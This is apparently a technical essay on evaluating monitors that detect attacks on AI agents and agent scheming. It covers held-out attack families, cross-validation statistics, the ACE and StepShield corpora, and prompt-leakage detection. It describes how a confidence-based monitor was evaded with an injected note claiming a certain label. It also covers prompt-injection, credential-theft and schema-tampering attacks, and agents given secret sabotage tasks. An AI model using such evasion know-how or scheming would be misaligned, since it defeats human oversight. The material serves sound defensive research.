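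Even a precise mean leaves the next family's score wide open. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a 95% range for a single new family is $0.77 \pm 2.45 \times 0.12 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/7}$, or 0.77 ± 0.31. The monitor might catch less than half of the new attacks or all of them. (The upper end of that range is above 1, which shows that the bell shape is a poor fit for recall.)

Geras and Sutton also propose ways to estimate the variance, but their variance treats the sources as fixed. They reject one estimator as far too large because its bias includes the variance between source averages, divided by $K$. That term is most of the uncertainty about a new family. A tester who used their recommended estimator would get an interval for retesting on the same seven families.

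### Seven monitors with shared training data

The t interval assumes that the seven scores are independent, but they are not. Each monitor trains on six families, and any two monitors share five of them. Mislabelled attacks in one family can therefore lower six of the seven scores at once. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) describe this as each observation having two roles, testing a model and helping to train the models tested on other observations.

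A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$ and each score has variance $v$. The true variance of the mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{v}{K}\left[1 + (K-1)\rho\right]$$

while the usual estimate averages $v(1-\rho)/K$. With seven families and a correlation of just 0.1, the true variance is 1.6/0.9, or about 1.8 times the estimate. The interval should then be ±0.15 instead of ±0.11.

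The tester can't measure $\rho$ from a single experiment and correct for it. The product of two folds' scores has an expected value equal to their covariance plus the square of the mean, and one experiment isn't enough to separate the two. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula estimates the variance of a K-fold cross-validation score without bias for every distribution of data, and found that naive formulas can badly underestimate it. Geras and Sutton prove the same for held-out sources, and report that the covariances are almost always positive in practice, so ±0.11 is more likely too narrow than too wide.

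The overlap between training sets may still matter less than it appears. O'Connell and Speiser show that the leading part of the variance in ordinary K-fold cross-validation doesn't depend on the number of folds, even though more folds mean more overlap. Leave-one-family-out is their leave-one-out case if each family counts as one observation. But the leading part dominates only when the sample is large enough, so it may not dominate with only seven families.

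Rerunning the evaluation with new random seeds doesn't show how the results would change with different held-out families. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new random choices, which measures how much the results vary with randomness in training and data splitting. They used the same domains every time, so the repeats don't show how the results would differ on other domains.

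### The next family, and the next thirty

A simpler argument uses neither standard deviations nor a normal distribution. If the seven known families and the unknown eighth are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the worst score. The new family is therefore worse than all seven with probability 1/8, or $1/(K+1)$ for $K$ known families, and slightly less if ties are possible.

The 1/8 figure is exact only when one fixed monitor scores all eight families. In leave-one-family-out, seven different monitors produce the known scores and an eighth, trained on all seven families, scores the new one, so the figure is an approximation. It is also an average over many imagined evaluations. A developer who happens to have collected seven easy families faces a higher risk than 1/8 and cannot tell this from the scores.

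Statisticians have built prediction methods on the same reasoning. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) develops intervals meant to contain a new observation from a new group, whatever the distributions look like. One method picks a single observation at random from each group, so that the draws are independent. It needs at least 19 groups to give a useful two-sided 90% interval, however many observations each group contains. Another method uses all the data by averaging the groups' full distributions, but in simulations with about 35 groups or fewer, its intervals tended to contain the new observation less than 90% of the time.

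A developer could set an alert threshold by taking one random attack from each of seven families that the monitor did not train on and using the lowest of the seven scores. If a new family is exchangeable with those seven, a random attack from it raises an alert with probability at least 7/8. The false-positive rate could be very high, because the threshold is set without using any benign runs.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) adapts jackknife+, which uses leave-one-out predictions, to grouped data. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) allows for a few observations from the new group itself, though its guarantee is still an average one. It would suit a developer who has just caught the first examples of a new attack.

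Developers may care more about the share of all attack families a monitor can detect reliably than about how it does on the next one. Suppose the tester decides in advance that a family passes if the monitor's recall on it is at least 70% at an agreed false-positive rate. If fewer than 90% of all families would pass, the chance that $n$ independently drawn families all pass is below $0.9^n$. This bound is 5.2% for 28 families and 4.7% for 29, so the tester needs 29 families, all passing, to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all families would pass. If one fails, the tester needs 46 families in total.

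| Families tested | Chance that the next is worse than all of them | Share that would pass, with 95% confidence, if all tested families passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | at least 47% |
| 7 | 12.5% | at least 65% |
| 14 | 6.7% | at least 81% |
| 29 | 3.3% | at least 90% |
| 59 | 1.7% | at least 95% |

The four near-perfect results that Nayan and colleagues reported for prompt-leakage attacks belong in the first row. In the running example, five of the seven families pass, which supports only the claim that the monitor would pass on at least 34% of families.

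The figures in the last column assume that the families are independent draws, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. If one language model wrote all 29 families from similar instructions, the monitor may pass or fail on them together, and the effective number of families is then much smaller than 29. Splitting one family into five variants adds very little evidence, even though it adds rows to the results table.

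### When the attacker picks the family

Both arguments assume that the next family is drawn at random. An attacker who can choose will look for a family that the monitor misses, so the 1/8 no longer applies. The 29-family result doesn't rule out this attack either, because it allows for the monitor missing up to 10% of families. If it misses exactly 10%, an attacker who tries seven families at random has a 52% chance of finding at least one that it misses, and an attacker who knows how the monitor works may be able to pick one without guessing.

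Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, give an example from a simpler setting than agents. They used language models to sort news articles into four topics, and appended text to the articles to try to change the answer to a topic of the attacker's choice. Their monitor raised an alarm when the model assigned a low probability to its own answer. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean calibration articles would set off an alarm.

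One attack was a fake note saying that editors had verified the article's category. On the three commercially hosted models, the monitor missed 51–70% of the answers that this note changed. The team then added one sentence, written by hand without querying any model, that called the label certain and asked for full probability. The monitor then missed 99–100%. The attack therefore required little more than knowing that the monitor relies on confidence.

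A held-out test that reported only AUROC would have missed most of the problem. AUROC fell only from 0.80–0.91 to 0.70–0.79, because most clean answers had a probability close to 1 and the hijacked ones were still slightly less confident. But the threshold was among the least confident clean answers, at 0.62 to 0.70, and nearly all the hijacked answers were above it.

### The mean, the worst fold and the full list

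The mean is the natural summary for someone who expects a typical new family, but it hides how much results differ between families. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with the best earlier method on VLCS, an image dataset made of four photo collections, holding out one collection at a time. Ordinary training was 1.5 points more accurate on average (77.4% versus 75.9%) but 4.3 points less accurate on one collection. Its accuracy ranged from 63.3% to 97.6% across the four collections.

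The worst fold is more relevant when attackers can choose the attack family, but it is bad for comparing evaluations because it tends to fall as families are added. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the expected worst score is about 0.65 for four families, 0.61 for seven and 0.53 for 29. A developer could therefore raise the worst score by testing fewer families. The lowest score may also come from a tiny family. In the study by Yao and colleagues, one held-out test had just ten hijacked answers, from six articles.

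A report should therefore always include the full list of family scores, with an interval for each score and the number of attacks and benign runs in each fold. The 0.58 in the example comes from 200 attacks and has an interval of about ±0.07, so it reflects a real weakness, not sampling error. The list may also show what the weak families have in common. If the 0.58 and the 0.64 both come from attacks that alter tool descriptions, the developer knows what to collect next. To compare two monitors, the tester can average the differences between their scores on each family, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty between families.

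### Choosing with the held-out family in view

All of these calculations assume that nobody used the held-out family to make a choice. Picking the best of ten checkpoints on that family breaks the assumption, and *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) provides a limit on how much luck can inflate the winning score. When all $M$ candidates face the same test data and their errors are not negatively correlated, the expected excess is at most

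$$\frac{M-1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{Var}(\hat{a}_i)}$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is the measured score of candidate $i$. With ten checkpoints and noise of 0.03 in each recall, the limit is 0.9 × √10 × 0.03, or about 0.085. That is the worst case. For ten equally good checkpoints with independent, bell-shaped errors, the expected excess is about 0.05, and checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces it further.

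Besides benefiting from luck, the winning checkpoint may really be better at this family without being better at others. Even a very large test set would then give a misleading estimate for new families.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz show how choosing settings on the test domain can produce a false finding. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, a method meant to ignore cues that change between domains, on handwritten digits whose colour relates to the label differently in each domain. When they chose settings on the test domain, invariant risk minimization reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training reached 58.5%. When they chose settings on data from the training domains, the two methods were about equal, at 51.8% and 52.0%. A developer without data from the test domain would have had no way to find the better settings.

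Researchers can also leak information between rounds. If a researcher sees the 0.58, adds training examples aimed at that weakness and reruns the evaluation, they have used the family to design the monitor, even if none of its attacks entered the training data. After a few such rounds, none of the seven families is really held out. Not using one or two families until the end avoids this, but the final test then covers only those families.

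Nested selection, in which the tester makes every choice using only the remaining families, keeps the test fair but doesn't guarantee a good choice. Yao and colleagues tested this with five families of injected text and five text classifiers. For each held-out family, they used the other four to choose between two warning scores. One was low confidence, and the other was how far the classifier's topic answer disagreed with its answer to a yes-or-no question about the same topic. Either score could also be reversed, so the procedure had only four options, far fewer than a developer has when training a monitor.

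There were enough hijacked answers for 24 combinations of classifier and held-out family. The procedure chose low confidence in 14 of them. In the other ten, its choice was clearly worse than low confidence on the held-out family in four, by 0.08 to 0.13 AUROC, and the remaining six were too uncertain to call. Averaged over families, using the procedure was worse than always using low confidence for one classifier and better for none.

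The choice was also unstable. When the team redrew the development and test articles 200 times, one classifier got the same score as in the original split only 14% of the time. With four families to learn from, small differences between scores are mostly noise. A simple rule fixed in advance did at least as well. A trained monitor has far more settings to choose, so its developer should include a similar fixed rule as a baseline in every fold.

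## Experiments that hold out a type of attack

A company might train a monitor on attacks that steal passwords or inject shell commands, then face an attacker who makes its agent use up a server's memory. Holding out a type of attack from training simulates this situation. King and colleagues ran this test with seven attack families and ten detectors on their corpus, ACE (Agent Cross-Layer Evidence). They recorded every session in two ways, so their results also show how much a detector's performance on new attacks depends on what it reads.

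### The ACE corpus

ACE contains 4,047 sessions, each a run of Claude Haiku 4.5 inside Anthropic's Claude Code program. The attacks use 12 mechanics. King and colleagues grouped these into seven families, following threat categories from OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of security risks.

| Held-out family | Mechanics | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Injected shell command | 264 |
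| Credential theft | Direct read; silent logging; redirected network traffic | 508 |
| Prompt injection | Tampered tool metadata; planted reference document; manipulated preferences | 195 |
| Unrequested writing | Instruction to write something the user did not ask for | 162 |
| Resource exhaustion | Endless loops and downloads | 109 |
| Persistence | Poisoned audit log; multi-stage persistence | 35 |
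| Schema tampering | Altered input fields in a tool's description | 85 |

An average over the seven families gives the 35 persistence attacks as much weight as the 508 credential thefts. Another 2,293 sessions count as negatives, including 1,002 in which an attack was in place but the agent never used the tool that carried it.

A session's application records contain the list of available tools and the transcript of messages, tool calls and results, which is roughly what most agent monitors read. King and colleagues also logged system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network address. A tampered tool may return an ordinary answer while it copies the user's credentials in the background, and the copying appears only in the system calls.

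The ten detectors are of four kinds:

- AdaBoost and XGBoost build a score from many small decision trees. They see only numbers, such as how many files a session opened.
- TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained to make predictions from tables. They take the labelled ACE sessions as input and keep their weights fixed.
- Three large Qwen3 language models read each session as text, along with descriptions of common threats and 14 labelled examples.
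- Three smaller language models also read text, but King and colleagues fine-tuned them on ACE, once for every held-out family and type of evidence. They chose each checkpoint on tool servers set aside from the training data, so the held-out family played no part in that choice.

### Pooled and held-out scores

For the pooled test, King and colleagues split the sessions into five parts with the same mix of mechanics and tested on each part in turn. Each cell in the table below gives the pooled AUROC, then the average AUROC over the seven held-out families, then the drop.

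| Detector | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost (trees) | 0.872 → 0.689 (0.183) | 0.905 → 0.733 (0.172) | 0.975 → 0.840 (0.135) |
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.922 → 0.703 (0.219) | 0.931 → 0.750 (0.181) | 0.988 → 0.850 (0.138) |
| TabPFN (tabular) | 0.933 → 0.633 (0.300) | 0.952 → 0.777 (0.175) | 0.986 → 0.874 (0.112) |
| TabICL (tabular) | 0.932 → 0.636 (0.296) | 0.947 → 0.764 (0.183) | 0.986 → 0.801 (0.185) |
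| Qwen3-235B (prompted) | 0.713 → 0.705 (0.008) | 0.783 → 0.775 (0.008) | 0.847 → 0.829 (0.018) |
| Qwen3-80B (prompted) | 0.676 → 0.678 (−0.002) | 0.781 → 0.725 (0.056) | 0.835 → 0.810 (0.025) |
| Qwen3-32B (prompted) | 0.724 → 0.672 (0.052) | 0.755 → 0.741 (0.014) | 0.831 → 0.723 (0.108) |
| Qwen2.5-3B (fine-tuned) | 0.916 → 0.713 (0.203) | 0.976 → 0.901 (0.075) | 0.992 → 0.881 (0.111) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fine-tuned) | 0.919 → 0.722 (0.197) | 0.967 → 0.882 (0.085) | 0.994 → 0.920 (0.074) |
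| Llama-3.1-8B (fine-tuned) | 0.925 → 0.688 (0.237) | 0.977 → 0.922 (0.055) | 0.984 → 0.791 (0.193) |

On application records, the seven detectors that learned from the full training data all beat every prompted model by at least 0.148 in the pooled test. On new attack families, they score between 0.633 and 0.722, and the prompted models score between 0.672 and 0.705. A developer who saw only the pooled scores would choose a trained detector and gain almost nothing from it against a new type of attack.

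The training may still have helped. The prompted models have 32 to 235 billion parameters and the fine-tuned ones three to eight billion, so a small model might have scored much lower before fine-tuning. Calculating the share of the training gain that the small models kept would require their scores before fine-tuning.

The drops in the table are also not exact generalisation gaps, because the two tests use different mixes of sessions. Prompted models given no examples provide a rough check on the effect of the mix. They learn nothing from ACE, so any difference between their pooled and held-out scores must come from the mix. Over three models, three types of evidence and two prompts, that difference ranges from −0.019 to 0.032, so most of the larger drops in the table are probably due to unfamiliarity with the held-out attack type. The check is rough because some of these models score barely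 above chance without examples, and scores from guessing can't be used to tell whether one set of sessions is harder than another.

### Why the type of evidence changes the gap

The seven trained detectors lose between 0.055 and 0.183 on system calls alone, compared with 0.183 to 0.300 on application records. A plausible reason is that attack families differ more in their text than in what they do to the machine. For example, an altered tool description and a poisoned web page look nothing alike in a transcript, but both may lead the agent to start an unexpected program, open extra files or contact an outside address. A detector can learn those signs from other families.

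Some attacks also leave almost no trace in one of the two records. In the pooled test, detectors reading application records averaged only 0.586 on credential theft through silent logging, because neither the theft nor the log entry appears in the transcript. Detectors reading system calls averaged 0.976 on the same attack. For planted reference documents, the averages were 0.906 on application records and 0.703 on system calls, because the attack only changes some text. A detector with both records can use whichever one shows the new attack.

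Held-out results for individual families fit this explanation. King and colleagues list them for BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they fine-tuned on summaries of the system calls. It scored 0.997 on persistence, 0.978 on unrequested writing, 0.877 on resource exhaustion, 0.853 on credential theft, 0.792 on schema tampering and 0.752 on shell commands, but only 0.606 on prompt injection, the family that contains the planted documents. The mean of 0.836 hides a failure that would matter a great deal to anyone worried about prompt injection. (The near-perfect persistence score rests on just 35 attacks.)

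Adding evidence doesn't always help. On new families, all ten detectors scored 0.052 to 0.241 higher with both records than with application records alone, but only four were clearly better with both than with system calls alone. The error bars describe retests on the same seven families, not performance on an eighth. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.922 on system calls to 0.791 on both. King and colleagues suggest that the smallest fine-tuned model lacked the capacity to use both records and the largest overfitted to the application text, while the middle one did well. Chance in training could explain the difference just as well, because the middle model has seven billion parameters and the largest eight, and each training run used a single random seed.

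Simple neural networks trained from scratch had a similar problem. One of them got its best pooled score, 0.897, with both records, but on new families it scored only 0.664 with both and 0.721 with application records alone. A developer who used the pooled score to choose its inputs would have picked the option that did worse on new families.

### Showing a prompted model other families

The prompted models learn from ACE only through 14 labelled sessions placed before the one they judge. For each held-out family, seven of these are attacks from the other six families and seven are benign. With both kinds of evidence, the examples raised AUROC on the held-out families by 8.2 to 20.9 percentage points, from 0.747 to 0.829 for Qwen3-235B, from 0.601 to 0.810 for Qwen3-80B and from 0.625 to 0.723 for Qwen3-32B.

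The held-out family was not entirely new to these models, however, because the prompt describes nine kinds of threat, including resource overload, log poisoning and altered tool schemas. King and colleagues kept these descriptions in the prompt whichever family they held out. With a plainer prompt that omits the descriptions, the examples still raised scores by 0.097 to 0.175, but the final scores were only 0.599 to 0.695. Including the descriptions is fair, since a developer can describe a threat without having any recorded attacks of that type, but it means the 0.829 score is for a threat that someone had anticipated.

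King and colleagues also tried examples that cover all seven families and scored both versions on the same sessions. Comparing the two versions comes much closer to measuring a true generalisation gap than the pooled scores do.

| Prompted model | No examples | Other families only | All families | Gap | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.747 | 0.832 | 0.842 | 0.010 | about 90% |
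| Qwen3-80B | 0.601 | 0.812 | 0.841 | 0.029 | about 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.811 | 0.086 | about 54% |

The shares are approximate because the scores without examples come from a slightly different set of sessions, and because the two sets of examples differ in more than the families they cover. The two larger models still seem to get most of the benefit without examples from the held-out family.

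The examples may help mainly by showing the models what a normal session looks like. A list of system-call counts means little to a reader who doesn't know how many files Claude Code usually opens. With the plainer prompt and no examples, all three models did worse with both kinds of record than with application records alone, which suggests that they couldn't interpret the counts. Giving them only the seven benign examples would test this. If most of the gain remained, it would have little to do with recognising attacks, and it might disappear when the company changed its agent.

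### StepShield and the rules that could not forget

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. It is a benchmark of 9,429 coding-agent trajectories, which language models wrote from 127 patterns of real or documented incidents, in six categories. Each harmful trajectory has a label for the step where the agent first goes wrong, because the benchmark mainly tests how soon a monitor notices.

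Its main measure is the early intervention rate. If $s_r$ is the first harmful step and $s_d$ the step at which the monitor first raises an alert, the rate is the share of detected harmful trajectories for which

$$s_r \le s_d \le s_r + 3$$

An alert before the first harmful step earns no credit, since at that point the agent has done nothing wrong.

Felicia and colleagues tested two monitors, leaving out one category at a time. The first is a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, given a safety prompt and worked examples. For each test, they removed the examples of the left-out category. The second is a set of 847 fixed text patterns. They compared each result with the monitor's overall rate on all six categories.

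| Category left out | Language-model judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Resource hijacking | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Supply-chain attack | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Destructive action | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Covert persistence | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Overall rate, nothing left out | 0.59 | 0.26 |

The average loss is 0.02 for the judge and 0.07 for the rules. Felicia and colleagues conclude that the judge generalises well across categories and that the rules are brittle.

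The result for the rules can't mean that, because they have no training phase and leaving out a category doesn't change them. They also produce the same output on a given trajectory every time, so their true loss from holding out a category is zero. ACE includes a comparable case in Falco, an open-source tool that applies fixed rules to system calls. Its score did not drop, going from 0.565 in the pooled test to 0.572 on the held-out families, both close to guessing.

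The numbers are also inconsistent. If each row gives the rules' rate on the category left out, the overall rate is a weighted average of the six rows, so it can't be 0.26 when the highest row is 0.24. The same problem arises if each row gives the rate on the other five categories, because those six rates, weighted by the number of detections behind each, must also average 0.26. Unchanged rules therefore could not have produced this column on the same data. Felicia and colleagues may have removed the patterns written for each left-out category, which would be a sensible test of a rule set, but they describe the rules as static and don't mention removing any.

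The paper's explanation for the largest drops is also doubtful. It attributes the low rates for supply-chain attacks and covert persistence to a lack of distinctive text patterns. But on a separate test set of 216 trajectories, the rules did best on those two categories, at 0.31 each.

The judge did lose its supply-chain examples, but its 0.02 figure comes from the same flawed comparison. An overall average can't show how the judge would have done on supply-chain attacks with those examples included. If that rate had been 0.75, the true loss would be 0.20, and if it had been 0.55, there would be no loss. The judge's standard prompt also lists the violation categories, so, as in ACE, the model may have had a description of the category that was supposed to be new to it.

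Even with the right comparison, the early intervention rate might not reveal a failure, because it excludes attacks that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor detects 80 of 100 attacks and catches 48 of them in time, a rate of 0.60. Without examples of the attack category, it detects only 20 and catches 12 in time. The rate is still 0.60, but the share of all attacks caught in time falls from 48% to 12%. Felicia and colleagues define this share as the early intervention rate multiplied by recall, but their leave-one-category-out table doesn't include it.

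The 216 trajectories provide better evidence about the rules because they come from incident templates that nobody used when developing the detection patterns. The rules wrongly flagged 18.6% of clean trajectories in the development data and 77.8% of those from the new templates. That increase is consistent with the developers having overfit the rules by hand. But the judge's false-positive rate fell from 36.4% to 5.6%, so the two sets must differ in more than whether the developers had seen the templates.

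### What the families have in common

Holding out a type of attack within one collection tests whether a monitor trained on some attack mechanisms can detect others. But the attack writers, the agent and the recording equipment stay the same. If they leave traces in every family, the monitor can use those traces to recognise a supposedly new attack.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) describes a classifier that reads each tool result before the agent does and looks for planted instructions. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for the vendor StackOne Technologies, divide the attacks by the harm intended: inserting the attacker's link in the agent's reply, changing who receives a message, or changing what the message contains. They trained three versions of the classifier, each without one of the types, and report that detection carries over cleanly to the type left out.

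But the attacks share much of their wording. Dingeto and Leeney chose a small classifier partly because the attacks keep repeating surface features such as fake audit-log markers, official-looking footers and certain kinds of domain names. In one example, a customer record contains a fake audit-log entry that gives an outside address as the new destination for account summaries. An attacker could use almost the same entry to change the message's content instead of its recipient. A classifier that learned to spot fake audit-log entries would catch both types of attack without learning to check recipients or content.

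ACE's attack families have more varied effects, but they all run in the same test environment. Every container holds the same invented credentials at the same paths. A local server intercepts all outside traffic, so an attempt to send stolen data to an unreachable address appears to succeed. King and colleagues acknowledge that the same attack would leave different system calls in a real deployment. The families also share a single agent. When King and colleagues switched to another agent, the ranking of the detectors changed.

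An experiment by King and colleagues suggests that shared details matter a lot for the best result in the main table, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC of 0.922 on system calls. The model's input text includes network addresses and the names of temporary files. When they replaced most of these with placeholders and retrained the model, its held-out AUROC fell to 0.759. That is about the same as XGBoost's 0.750 and slightly below TabPFN's 0.777, and those two used only counts. When they hid the names only at test time, the score fell to 0.620.

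The placeholders removed some legitimate evidence, since an unfamiliar destination is a real sign of data theft. But any associations the model had learned for names came from benign sessions and other attack families in the same laboratory. The reserved addresses that ACE uses as fake destinations can't explain much of the drop, because a rule that flags connections to them catches only 2.7% of malicious sessions. The names of temporary files are a more likely source, and an attacker can change those freely.

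## Experiments that hold out the generator, the author or the watched agent

One team built all seven attack families in ACE and ran them on one agent, so a detector could do well on a held-out family by recognizing that team's or agent's habits. To measure how much this matters, a tester has to change the program or model that generates the attacks, the person who writes them, or the agent whose runs the monitor reads.

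### Four generators with one habit in common

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues built to detect theft of a chatbot's hidden instructions, has the smallest gap. Its test leaves out one attack generator at a time. But AdvGuard reads only users' prompts, not tool calls or tool results, so it offers at most indirect evidence about monitors for agents.

Of the four generators, one paraphrases requests for the instructions, PLeak optimises its queries against substitute models, PromptFuzz mutates existing prompts, and LeakAgent trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. For each generator in turn, Nayan and colleagues trained a classifier on about 8,000 graphs of related queries and tested it on about 2,000, half of them attacks. Mean recall was 99.98%, with no false positives. The only misses were on PLeak, about one attack graph in a thousand.

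The way AdvGuard builds these graphs explains much of the result. It turns each query into an embedding and links it to the most similar earlier query in the session, provided the similarity exceeds a threshold set on 10,000 benign queries. Linked queries form a cluster $C$, which gets the score

$$s_C = \sum_{(i,j) \in C} w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of two linked queries. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high scores, and the trained classifier then decides which of those are attacks. Its inputs are the similarity values and the pattern of links. It never receives the words, so it can't have learned that the queries ask for hidden instructions. It can learn only that somebody keeps asking for nearly the same thing, and how the repeats branch.

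All four generators produce many variants of one request. The benign prompts come from sources such as collections of maths problems, reading-comprehension questions and general instructions, and most are unrelated to one another. Leaving out one generator removes its wording from the training data, but the data still contain repetitive prompts from the other three.

An experiment that added AdvGuard's parts one by one supports the same conclusion. On three sets of real or simulated conversations, the text classifier alone caught 69% of the attacks. Adding the statistical test, which is not trained on attacks, raised recall to 100%, with false-positive rates of 0%, 3.5% and 6.7%. The trained graph classifier could not raise recall further, but it cut the false-positive rates to 0%, 0% and 3.2%. So training adds the ability to tell an attacker from someone having a long conversation about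 one subject. The held-out test hardly examined that ability, because its benign prompts were of familiar kinds.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the pattern of links matters as well as the amount of similarity. A network given only summary numbers averaged 40% accuracy on four attack collections, while one given the links averaged 100%. But the statistical test, which also uses a single summary number, detected every attack, so the first network's low accuracy may just be the result of poor training.

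The full system made more errors under harder conditions. When the team hid queries from the same four generators in streams of benign prompts, its recall ranged from 91.1% to 100%. In a stream of real conversations with one attack for every nine benign queries, its false-positive rate was 3.4%, so about one in four alerts was false.

To find out whether the classifier recognises theft or repetition, a tester needs sessions in which the two come apart.

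| | Queries resemble one another | Queries differ |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The four generators | An attacker asks for one rule at a time, in several languages and under different pretexts |
| Benign | A job applicant asks for forty versions of one cover letter | Unrelated everyday questions |

The held-out test mostly compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right one, where both explanations predict a perfect score. The graph classifier will almost certainly do badly in the top-right cell. If the queries don't resemble one another, no large cluster forms and the graph classifier never runs, leaving only the text classifier. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that varied wording can reduce the system's sensitivity. The cover letters are the more interesting case, because their links might branch differently from an attacker's.

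### From invented scheming to working environments

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, changed the generator much more. They tuned monitors on fictional trajectories written by language models and tested them on agents working in real software environments. The monitors were meant to detect scheming, in which an agent appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own goal.

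Each monitor is a general language model prompted to give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. It reads the user's messages, tool calls and results, but not the agent's private reasoning. In the main experiments, only the prompt and the choice of model depend on labelled examples.

Two pipelines supplied 1,000 training trajectories each, half of them scheming:

- In STRIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a whole trajectory in one response, including the tool results. Claude Sonnet 4 judges how real it looks, and Gemini revises it until it scores at least 7 out of 10.
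- In Gloom, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the agent and another plays the computer, making up a result for each tool call.

The 7,500 test trajectories come from ControlArena, an open-source collection of environments in which agents run real commands and code. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced a third of them. In the scheming half, the agent had a secret second task, such as adding a hidden administrator account to a cloud configuration. A program checked whether the agent had completed the secret task, and Storf and colleagues discarded the runs in which the agent had not, about 49% of those with a secret task. They removed the secret instruction from the remaining runs before the monitor read them.

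The generator, the tasks, the tools and most of the agents change between training and test. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated STRIDE and was also the agent in a third of the test runs. If scores had collapsed, the experiment could not have shown which change was responsible. A good score is easier to interpret because it means the monitor handled all the changes together.

The main measure is a partial AUROC, which ignores false-positive rates above 20%:

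$$\text{pAUROC} = \frac{1}{0.2}\int_0^{0.2} R(x)\,dx$$

Here $R(x)$ is the recall when the false-positive rate is $x$. The result is the average recall over that range, so guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts with each of three models and kept the combination that did best on each synthetic dataset, Gloom and STRIDE. The combination chosen on Gloom scored 0.853 on ControlArena, and the one chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866. Neither had ControlArena examples to learn from.

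In a smaller experiment, the team fine-tuned an open model, Kimi K2.6, on the 2,000 synthetic trajectories. Its score on other synthetic runs rose from 0.866 to 0.897, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.907 on ControlArena. The higher score on ControlArena doesn't mean the monitor works better on unfamiliar data, because the two sets differ in difficulty and a length limit had removed 45% of the runs from SHADE-Arena, one of the two hardest environments.

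Measuring a generalisation gap also requires a monitor tuned on data like the test set. Storf and colleagues chose a model and prompt using 1,000 separate ControlArena runs and edited the prompt once. The resulting monitor scored 0.81 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.83). Taken at face value, this gives a gap of about −0.05. Familiar data is unlikely to make a monitor worse, and a more likely reason for the negative gap is that the 1,000 runs covered only some of the five environments. The experiment provides no evidence that synthetic data limited the monitors' performance, but it can't establish the size of the gap.

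### Where more tuning stopped helping

The Kimi experiment compared several ways of tuning on the same test runs. The cells below are partial AUROCs.

| Environment | Untuned | Best of 15 prompts | Edited by people | Rewritten by a program | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench (command line) | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code (cloud set-up) | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
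| AgentDojo (office and banking) | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| SHADE-Arena (long office tasks) | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.826 |
| RogueEval (code that runs or tests models) | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.655 | 0.737 |

Picking the best of 15 prompts raised the overall score by 0.19, and nearly all of that gain came from three environments. None of the more resource-intensive methods clearly improved on this, and the automatic rewriting did noticeably worse in RogueEval.

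Any sensible prompt would probably have produced some of the 0.19. Only the part that came from ranking the prompts correctly can be credited to the synthetic data, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the ranking was more reliable on STRIDE than on Gloom. When the prompts were ranked on STRIDE, the best one beat the median on ControlArena, and the median beat the worst. When they were ranked on Gloom, the median prompt did at least as well on ControlArena as the best one, although the error bars overlapped, so Gloom scores could be used to rule out a bad prompt but not to choose between decent ones.

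Storf and colleagues also tried to improve on the winning prompts with the closed models. In one method, people studied the monitor's mistakes and edited the prompt for up to three rounds, and in another, a program rewrote it. Only human editing on STRIDE significantly improved performance on ControlArena. The other attempts made no clear difference or made performance worse. The team concludes that tuning beyond a simple prompt sweep overfits.

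Human editing on Gloom fits that description, since it raised the training score and left the test score where it was. In general, though, the training scores didn't rise significantly either, and that looks more like a plateau than overfitting. The starting point matters too. The highest score that any of the closed models reached on ControlArena, 0.895, came from human editing on Gloom that began with a one-line prompt. (Anyone who picks that prompt because of its test score is choosing on the held-out data.)

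An advantage of a fitted prompt over fitted weights is that people can read what the tuning added. One automatically rewritten prompt grew to several pages, with warnings about agents that turn borderline decisions into permanent "precedents" and separate advice for content moderation, resource allocation and recruitment. These concerns are reasonable, but they help little in spotting a hidden administrator account. When the human editors told the monitor to be more suspicious of one kind of action, its judgement of every trajectory changed, so fixing one mistake tended to cause another.

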